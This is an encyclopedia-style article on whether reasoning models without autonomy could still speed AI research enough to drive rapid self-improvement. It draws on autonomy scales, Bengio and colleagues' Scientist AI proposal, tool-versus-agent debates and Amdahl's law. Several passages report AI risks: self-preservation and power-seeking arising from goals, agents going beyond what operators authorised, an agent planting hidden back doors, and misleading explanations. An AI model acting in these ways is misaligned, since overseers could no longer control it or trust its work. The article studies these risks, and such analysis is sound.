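# Whether non-autonomous reasoning models could still drive rapid AI self-improvement

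## Reasoning models, agents and self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a cycle in which better AI systems make AI research more productive, and that research produces still better systems. Many accounts describe a machine that does the research alone. Some researchers propose building systems that reason well but cannot pursue long tasks by themselves. It is an open question whether that would prevent rapid self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of thinking, programming and reading results, and a system can help with that work while people make the decisions and carry them out. The dispute depends on a few terms that researchers use loosely.

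### A model that answers and a system that acts

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought; Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares them to an internal scratchpad in plain English. On a mathematics problem, the steps might include a false start, a check and a second attempt before the model gives its answer, which is also text.

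*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as software systems, containing one or more AI models, that operate in an environment and take actions within it. The software that lets a model act, for instance by opening a web page or running a program, is called a tool. This definition includes even a programming assistant that waits until someone calls on it. The argument about self-improvement needs a narrower definition, in which an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions such as running code without a person approving each one. A non-autonomous model returns text, code or analysis on request, and people decide what to do with the output and then do it.

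Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Suppose a researcher who currently lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during training wants to test whether lowering it to zero would produce a better model.

With a non-autonomous model, the researcher has to run the experiments and report back to the model. The researcher describes the idea and asks what to expect. The model returns a prediction, a plan and a program to carry it out. The plan is to train two small models that differ only in the learning rate, and to repeat each run three times because chance affects the outcome. The researcher reads the program, corrects a file path, reserves some chips and starts the runs. One of them crashes overnight. In the morning the researcher pastes in the error message, gets a corrected program, reads it and starts again. When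 the scores arrive, the model finds that the difference between the two learning rates is smaller than the variation between repeated runs at the same rate, and it suggests a larger test. The researcher then decides whether the result would justify using the chips.

An agent gets the same request, along with access to the code, a set of chips and a spending limit. It writes the program, starts the runs, notices the crash within minutes and fixes the fault. It compares the scores, finds that the test was too small and starts a larger one. It may also try a third setting that nobody asked for. The researcher comes back to a written summary.

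The same reasoning model could be used in both arrangements. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that developers can choose a system's autonomy deliberately, because they can require even a very capable system to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy, the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For example, a system that runs all day in the background but can call only a calculator has a good deal of autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A strictly non-autonomous model has little of either, since it changes nothing outside the conversation and does nothing between requests.

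### Degrees of autonomy

Between a model that only answers and an agent that runs the whole test lie other ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Explains, predicts, criticises a plan | Writes and runs the code, chooses every step |
| Writing code that a person runs | Produces the program for the experiment | Checks it, starts it, brings back the results |
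| Running code inside a fixed script | Proposes a change, receives a score, proposes another | Sets the goal, the measure and the limits beforehand |
| Choosing the next step itself | Picks the experiment, judges the result, picks another | Gives the goal and reads the summary |

A model run in a loop by a fixed script is hard to classify as autonomous or non-autonomous. *When AI builds itself* describes a similar setup, a standard test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. It does more than give advice, because no person approves the individual trials. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Claude cannot choose to pursue a different question. Anyone who wants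 to withhold autonomy from models has to decide whether such a loop counts as autonomous.

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, named for the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). At the lowest level the user does the long-term planning and the system helps on demand, while at the highest the user can only watch. The labels are easy to confuse with those of other scales, which name the machine's role instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets Feng and colleagues' levels beside those of Morris and colleagues (2023). In Morris and colleagues' scale, "AI as a consultant" means a system that does substantial work but only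 when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues' "user as a consultant" means nearly the reverse, a system that plans and acts over long periods and asks the user for guidance.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, offers a scale from 0 to 5 for how much AI contributes to a research task. O*NET is a database of American occupations and their tasks. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request under supervision, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A non-autonomous model fits best at 2 or 3. Anthropic has since adopted the scale to rate its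 own research and development, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026.

### The research cycle and where the computing power goes

AI research moves through a cycle. Someone has an idea, designs an experiment to test it, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, and decides whether to drop the idea, test it again at a larger scale, or build it into the next model. The decision usually leads to new ideas, and the cycle starts over.

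Two kinds of staff share this work at frontier AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

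Epoch AI divides the same cycle into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and lists more than sixty tasks within them. The list includes work that a simpler description of the cycle leaves out. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, maintaining large clusters of chips, and keeping the customer-facing service stable. A non-autonomous model can diagnose a failing cluster, but somebody else has to restart the machines.

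Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), basic research and other development work. The split is approximate because Epoch AI inferred it from reports of OpenAI's total computing costs and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

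Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. Its share is large because an improvement in a small model may shrink or vanish in a big one, and Epoch AI notes that finding out whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of computing power. Companies also make "derisking" runs, which are trials to prepare for the final training run. Serving users is another large expense. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development computing and $2.7 billion for inference, which means running finished models to produce answers. An experiment that a model proposes uses the same chips as one that a person proposes, whether a person or a model starts it.

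### What "rapid" can mean

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without AI help. At 2x, a calendar year brings two years of progress. The term refers to AI progress as a whole, and doubling the speed of a single task, such as writing a piece of code, may speed up overall progress by much less. Calculating the speed-up requires a way to measure progress. One measure Toner and colleagues mention is the computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of training loss, the error score that training reduces. If better methods reach the same loss with half the computing power, that counts as progress even if the company has no more chips than before.

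Rapid progress can mean three different things. The mildest is a constant gain of about 2x, so that five years' worth of progress at the old pace takes two and a half years. The second is a constant gain of 10x or more, which cuts those five years to six months or less. In both cases the pace jumps once and then stays the same, so a company could achieve either by adopting one very good tool and never improving it.

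Progress that keeps accelerating can start out slower than a large constant gain and later overtake it. A toy case shows that this is possible, though not that it is likely. Suppose AI provides no help at first, but the speed doubles after each year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half, and five years' worth is complete after a little over 23 months. After six months, this process has covered half a year of progress, while a constant 10x gain has covered five years' worth. By the end of the second year, the toy formula gives unlimited progress. No real process could deliver that, so the doubling would have to stop somewhere.

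Forecasts do not always separate these meanings. Transformer reports an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times faster, a range that covers the mildest meaning and extends well into the next. According to the same article, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought Research, considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible. That figure measures how far capabilities rise, so it cannot be compared directly with an estimate of how much progress speeds up.

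Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism usually proposed for accelerating AI progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes the aim of recursive self-improvement as turning gains in an AI system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet that standard. If a model makes a program faster a hundred times in a row, the process is recursive only if the faster program helps to produce a system that is better at making improvements. Even then, progress need not accelerate, since each round may add less than the one before. Toner and colleagues call one such outcome a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but capabilities still level off.

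In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. It gets separate attention because new chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can start using a better algorithm much sooner.

Definitions also differ on whether the loop can include people. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and separately describes a future in which people still set research directions while efficiency gains compound. Its definition therefore excludes non-autonomous models. A broader definition requires only that better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI, so people can be involved at every step.

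### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to automated AI research

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wanted this to happen. His paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends" on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

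He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a passage Vinge later quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. The argument depends only on the machine's skill at design, so a machine that handed its drawings to human engineers would satisfy the premise just as well.

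In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, later framed the matter in economic terms, as a question about the growth rate that follows when a mind reinvests its intellectual work in improving its own ability to do such work. He presented this as an open problem.

By the 2020s, AI companies were themselves addressing the possibility of AI self-improvement. According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, included a scenario in which a system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. OpenAI has since announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In June 2026 Anthropic published an account of how far its models had come towards building their successors, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*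 (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the matter with lawmakers.

This argument starts from researchers who already use AI in their daily work, a more ordinary case than Good's machine. Toner and colleagues found that some observers see this use as the early stage of the feedback loop Good described, while others compare it to modern programming languages replacing machine code or digital spreadsheets replacing paper.

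## The case for withholding agency and the objection from research speed

The proposal to let AI systems reason but not act on their own responds to the fear that people could lose control of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues for it in detail and sketches a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing any goal.

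### The safety case

A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computing power and influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect even harmless-looking goals to lead to self-preservation and power-seeking. Choosing better goals is hard because developers cannot list in advance everything a system must not do, and training can instil a different goal from the one they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. This is a toy example, but incidents in 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators had authorised give developers a more concrete reason for caution.

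The argument for withholding agency has five steps:

1. A catastrophic loss of human control would come mainly from AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Nobody knows how to give a highly capable system goals that are reliably safe.
3. A system poses this danger only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act, and goals.
4. Developers can build a highly intelligent system that explains and predicts, without giving it goals or much ability to act.
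5. AI reasoning can therefore advance, and people can have much of the benefit, while developers withhold agency.

The third step depends on how Bengio and colleagues define its terms. Intelligence covers both knowledge and the ability to reason with it. "Affordances", their term for the ability to act, are the things a system can do to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A program trained only to estimate probabilities accurately has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers make one of the possible answers count double.

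In their view, removing any one of the three would eliminate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Their design removes goals and also reduces the ability to act, because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

A present-day reasoning model that only answers requests would have just one of these two safeguards. Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model has no goals while it is only learning to predict human text, but typically acquires some when it is later trained to follow instructions and please users. Keeping such a model away from tools limits what it can do but doesn't remove those goals. The goals matter a great deal for whether people can trust the model's answers, but less for research speed, because neither safeguard makes a correct answer less useful.

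### How Scientist AI would work

The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that might explain a body of data and gives each one a probability, and the inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. A theory's probability is higher the better it predicts the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely.

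Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine returns the probability that Y is correct. Ideally this is an average over every theory T, weighted by how probable the data make that theory:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose a researcher asks whether lowering the learning rate to zero would produce a better model, and two theories remain plausible given the data. One has a probability of 0.7 and gives the change a 90% chance of helping, while the other has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 20% chance. Weighting each theory's prediction by its probability gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 90%, which is far too confident.

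Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network, the type of program behind today's language models, would have to approximate the sum. The world model would generate much of the network's training data. Bengio and colleagues add several precautions to keep the system from developing goals. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training rewards fit to a fixed body of data, so changing the world would not increase its reward. Users can also ask for a forecast that assumes nobody will read it, which removes any chance of the system choosing a forecast for its effects.

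In 2025 this was a research plan. Similar methods had worked only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than the ones leading AI companies use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown how to scale these methods up. Their nearer-term plan, which offers weaker guarantees, is to adapt existing language models to check other AI systems.

The boundary between predicting and acting may also be less firm than the design requires. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs as moves. Another commenter offered a version of the case that doesn't need a sharp boundary, in which training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards results in the world and the longer the period over which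 those results count. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would be near the dangerous end, and training it only on the quality of its answers would be near the safe end. Current reasoning models fall somewhere between. This version is easier to defend, but it supports only a claim of lower risk, not the original goal of safety by design.

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it and reporting what happened. They treat this as misuse. A researcher who asks a non-autonomous model about an experiment, runs the experiment and pastes in the results does much the same thing, but more slowly, and can refuse any step.

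### Using it for AI research

AI research is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues intend for the system. The others are to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress" in general and to act as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's proposed action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

They describe a research cycle that never requires the AI to act. The system forms competing theories from existing data, then proposes experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish between the theories. People carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

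They would use the system in AI research to find out whether anyone can build an assuredly safe superintelligent agent (one that surpasses human abilities), and if so, how. They think the world may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a hostile one. An agent doing this research might deceive them, for example by supplying code with a hidden back door, but they expect to be able to trust a system without goals.

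In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could greatly speed up AI research. If AI systems matched a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory could run many copies of a system at once on the chips that had trained it, and would work considerably faster. They fear that far more powerful systems might then soon follow ones that pose moderate risks. They connect this with recursive self-improvement, a term that they, like Anthropic, use only for AI development without people. But a company can also run many copies of a system that only answers questions. This would add research capacity too, since that capacity comes from intelligence and chips, but people would still have to put it to use.

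### The objection from research speed

The objection from research speed is that people would use the answers of a system without goals to build more powerful AI very quickly, including the kind of AI the safety case was meant to avoid. Someone can raise this objection and still agree that the system itself would never seize control. The objection needs four premises.

| Premise | A reason to doubt it | Section that tests it |
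|---|---|---|
| 1. Much of AI research consists of work that non-autonomous models can do | Models may write good code and still choose poor experiments | "Model-written kernels and algorithms"; "The AlphaChip dispute over chip floorplanning"; "Whether models can supply research ideas and judgement" |
| 2. People who carry out the models' advice would not slow research too much | Human working hours, or the supply of chips for experiments, may set the pace | "Amdahl's law and research with people in the loop"; "Research taste and experiment compute as limits on progress"; "How much faster AI development became with people directing it"; "Whether advice alone would give the same speed-up" |
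| 3. The gains feed into the next model, which speeds up research further | Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before | "When faster research becomes self-sustaining" |
| 4. Fast growth in capabilities is dangerous even if no system acts alone | The same models might also speed up work on safety | "What faster progress does to the safety case" |

Progress can keep accelerating only if the third premise holds, because the first two alone would give a constant gain. Training data is one possible channel for that feedback. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a general system without goals could write examples that developers use to train a narrower one, so its answers could go into another model without anyone first acting on its advice.

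The forecast that non-autonomous models could speed up research counts against withholding agency only if fast progress is dangerous. Toner and colleagues describe two risks of automating AI research: people may understand and oversee less of it, and they may have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Non-autonomous models reduce the first risk because a person still reads the advice and starts each experiment, although someone in a hurry may approve a lot without understanding it. The second risk remains because it depends on the pace of progress, and it affects governments and the public as well as researchers.

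Even if all four premises are true, goals could still be the main source of danger. The premises would show that withholding agency is not enough by itself. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that it is enough, and they also call for laws and international treaties. The objection does more to weaken the hope, in the last step of their argument, that AI reasoning can keep improving while the danger stays contained.

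### Tools, agents and services

Writers on AI risk were debating whether to withhold agency from AI well before reasoning models existed. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity that wanted to ensure that a future superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human ones. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had neglected a safer option, which he called a tool.

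Karnofsky defined both a tool and an agent as software that calculates which action would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows its calculation to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, which would let them leave the execution out.

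Some people had told Karnofsky that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably be an agent. He disagreed, and thought that developers could put a tool through a "quite powerful" process of self-improvement that would stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He was defending tools, but his proposal supports much of the objection from research speed, since it allows for powerful self-improvement with no agent involved. The stopping point keeps the process safe, and somebody has to choose one and keep to it even if competitors do not.

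Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year that showing a plan to a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. Requiring explanations that users find convincing could make matters worse, because a misleading explanation may convince them just as well. He also argued that a tool good enough to outdo people on hard problems would need to be a capable researcher. For example, computer scientists took about 30 years to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own code, and AI research requires the same skills.

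Another objection is that people will not keep using AI only as a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that a person who must approve every step slows the work, and the faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing that person. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly caused the losses.

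The technical reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would, and an AI system that picks its own data and experiments has a similar advantage. The chess example may not carry over to AI research, though, because a chess program can play millions of games with clear results, while it may take months to find out whether a research decision was right.

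Gwern's economic argument and the objection from research speed are hard to accept in full at the same time. If human involvement slows research as much as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* claims, models that only advise would speed it up much less than agents would. Withholding agency would then keep research slower, but companies would have a strong motive to stop withholding it. If human involvement adds little delay, companies could accept the restriction, but it would do little to slow them.

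Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a third position. He replaced the single superhuman mind that Karnofsky and his critics had discussed with Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Earlier studies of superintelligence, he observed, had typically imagined a mind inside a rational agent. Drexler argued that these services could automate AI development itself, with no unified agent in charge. One service might suggest a change to a model, another write the code and a third test it, and none would need an aim beyond its own task.

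Drexler's model supports the safety case, because it suggests that people could have very advanced AI without building a powerful agent. It also supports the objection, because AI development would speed up anyway. It leaves open whether strictly non-autonomous models would speed up development too, since a service that runs tests without asking anyone does more than answer questions.

### Two readings of present use

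By July 2025, when Toner and colleagues held their workshop, researchers at the leading AI companies were already using their companies' newest models, often before the public could. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies were also using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, which had previously required human judgement. A model can grade solutions without any autonomy, and companies use the grades directly to train other models.

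Observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop here expect a small gain at first, perhaps 20% in research productivity. They think the gain could grow to tenfold and then a hundredfold as AI takes over more of the work, and that faster research would soon remove the remaining bottlenecks. Those who see ordinary tooling expect AI to take over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. They think rapid progress on those tasks means only that researchers will soon reach the harder ones. A variant of this view allows for very fast research in which people remain central, because progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

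Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle in advance which reading is right, because people on each side can explain away whatever does not fit. In their example, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One observer would attribute this to limited general intelligence, while another would blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect the problem to disappear once that software improved. They still suggest some things to track inside AI companies, such as whether researchers whose tasks AI has taken over keep moving to new kinds of work that are hard to automate.

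## Amdahl's law and research with people in the loop

As AI speeds up some research tasks but not others, the slower tasks take up a growing share of the total time. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit on the overall speedup. The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 considered how much faster a program can run on many processors at once. Some parts of a program have to run one step after another, so extra processors don't speed them up. The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who gives some tasks to a model and does the rest.

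### The formula and an example

If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, the overall speed-up S is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days: 40 for coding, 30 for analysing results and working out ideas, and 30 for steps that only a person can do. A model that makes coding 10 times faster cuts those 40 days to four. The project then takes 64 days, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10), or about 1.56x. If the model also makes analysis and idea work five times faster, those 30 days shrink to six, the project takes 40 days, and the speed-up is 2.5x.

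The researcher's own 30 days now make up three quarters of the project, so further improvements to the model help less and less. Making coding 100 times faster instead of 10 would save only another 3.6 days. Even if the model did its whole share instantly, the project would still take 30 days, which caps the speed-up at 3.3x.

The cap depends only on how much of the work stays at its old speed:

| Share of the old working time that stays with people | Highest possible speed-up |
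|---|---|
| 50% | 2x |
| 30% | 3.3x |
| 10% | 10x |
| 4% | 25x |
| 1% | 100x |
| 0.05% | 2,000x |

A company could in principle double its research speed while people still did half of the old work. For a tenfold gain, people could do at most a tenth of it, even if models did everything else instantly.

### Which steps stay with people

When a model cannot act, a person still has to set the goal, start the runs, check the output and decide what to do next. In the earlier learning-rate example, the researcher needed only seconds to paste in the error message from a crashed run, but by then the project had lost most of a night.

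The human share of the hours worked can therefore be much smaller than the human share of the elapsed time. Suppose a model needs ten attempts to fix a program and spends a minute on each. The researcher, busy with other things, takes half an hour each time to run the new version and come back with the result. The repair takes more than five hours, though the researcher may have worked on it for only a few minutes. An agent could finish in little more than ten minutes if the program runs quickly.

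People must start runs and carry results back and forth because developers have withheld agency from the model, but they can choose how much of the remaining work to do themselves. A researcher can follow the model's advice about which experiment to run next, or approve a program after a glance. The model still takes no action, but the person does little more than click. A rule against autonomous action therefore does not by itself guarantee the 30 days of human work in the example, because that total depends on how carefully people do their part.

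### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort will keep growing with the size of the task, however good the AI becomes. Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions. A fraction of them, written ν (the Greek letter nu), are novel, which means that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces the AI can handle. If each kind of effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions E, total human effort H is:

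H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three constants stand for the average effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the task. A better AI system lowers the constants, but as long as some decisions remain novel, a task twice as large needs twice the human effort.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel and human effort comes to about 0.84 units per decision, with 0.30 spent on specifying, 0.05 on checking and 0.49 on correcting errors. A much more accurate AI system that also catches 80% of its own mistakes reduces the total to 0.36. Correcting errors then takes only about 0.04 units, but specifying still takes 0.30. Human effort has fallen by more than half, but it can't fall much further because most of what remains is specifying. Liang chose the numbers behind these results, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

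Liang also describes what would make the framework fail. Automated tests or mathematical proofs can check an answer without anyone inspecting it. One general instruction can settle many small decisions. An AI system that learned a person's wishes during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail.

AI research is a hard case for the model because some research goals are easy to state and measure. "Reach the same training loss with less computing power" needs little further specification, and a test run measures the result. Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the task at all when the goal is fully specified and checking is automatic, as in the search for good training settings. But Liang regards new architectures and training methods as almost entirely novel, and argues that extra copies of an AI system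 would not help much with them because each insight depends on the one before.

But Liang also allows that a system thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of such insights in a few days. The AI would then be supplying the novel ideas, and the pace of research would depend largely on how long people take to act on each one. If every insight needs an experiment that somebody has to start and report back on, most of the hundredfold advantage in thinking speed is lost.

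### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies have already had to deal with AI that produces work faster than people can check it. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

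The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46x. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

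Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that a person reviewed and commented on stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took at least about 63 hours from first edit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

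Review became the slow step, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. The company then got round this limit by letting much of the new code skip human review. In the formula, p rose because machines took over part of the checking. Quality did not obviously drop. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and AI-written code did not need an unusual number of follow-up fixes. He and his colleagues caution that these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

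The study covers one company with generous budgets for AI tools, and it counts pull requests, which are a poor measure of how useful the code was. The developers also used tools such as Claude Code that can run programs themselves. With a strictly non-autonomous model, the developers would have had to run the code as well as review it.

Human reviewers elsewhere also seem to be less involved. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. The evidence conflicts on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But He and colleagues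 found no difference in the number of rounds, though AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked at leading open-source AI projects, which are closer to the work in question. It found that code output was growing while human review comments per line were falling. It also quotes a warning from Anthropic that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, barely looks at raw code any more. If that is common, AI companies are handling the bottleneck much as the software company did.

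### Where the law's assumptions fail

Amdahl's law describes a fixed list of sequential tasks, but researchers change the list when the time a task takes changes. If coding becomes 10 times faster, the researcher in the example might write three times as much code and test ideas that were previously not worth the time. Coding then takes 12 days and the whole project takes 72. The same project would have taken 180 days at the old coding speed, which suggests a speed-up of 2.5x. With the original amount of code, the speed-up would have been only 1.56x. The real gain lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the extra code was worth. Estimates of the gain from AI can therefore be too high if they count every new task at the time it would have taken without AI, and too low if they include only the original tasks.

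Researchers can also use a model's fast work to replace some of their own slower work. Instead of spending a day deciding which of five settings to test, a researcher might have the model write code for all five. That reduces the human share of the work, provided there are enough chips to run the tests.

Tasks also overlap in time. In the example, the researcher works for 30 days and the model for ten. If the model needs no attention during its ten days, the researcher can spend them on a second project and finish a project every 30 days on average instead of every 40. Overlap raises output to the 3.3x cap but no further, because the researcher is then always busy. It doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. And if two tasks already run side by side, speeding up the shorter one saves no time.

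A company can hire more people to do the human part, but they have to coordinate. Liang extends the novelty model to teams by adding coordination work for every pair of people who must keep their work consistent, and this work increases as AI raises each person's output. With the numbers Liang chose, AI that raises each person's output tenfold shrinks the best team size from 100 to about 18, and the whole task gets done only about 1.8 times faster. The result depends heavily on how much coordination work Liang assumes, and AI might reduce that work by keeping track of what everyone is doing.

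The most important change over time is that p, the automated share of research tasks, grows as models improve. Forecasters include this growth in their models. For example, Tom Davidson and Epoch AI both let p rise from 20% to 100%, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Each halving of the human share doubles the cap, so the last few percentage points of automation raise it the most. Going from 98% to 99% raises the cap from 50x to 100x, while going from 20% to 21% hardly changes it.

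### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI research accelerates to extreme speeds within a few years. Its *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that AI would make this research 25 times faster once it could do the job of the best human researcher, and 250 and 2,000 times faster at two later stages. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to limit a system after a speedup of as little as 2x.

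The scenario's forecasters had anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law would seem to cap the gain at 2x. But if the system chooses much better experiments, researchers need fewer of them and spend less time carrying them out. The same applies to the 100-day project, which takes 40 days with the model's help. If better choices halved the number of experiments and all the work that goes with them, the project would take 20 days, a speed-up of 5x, which is above the supposed cap of 3.3x.

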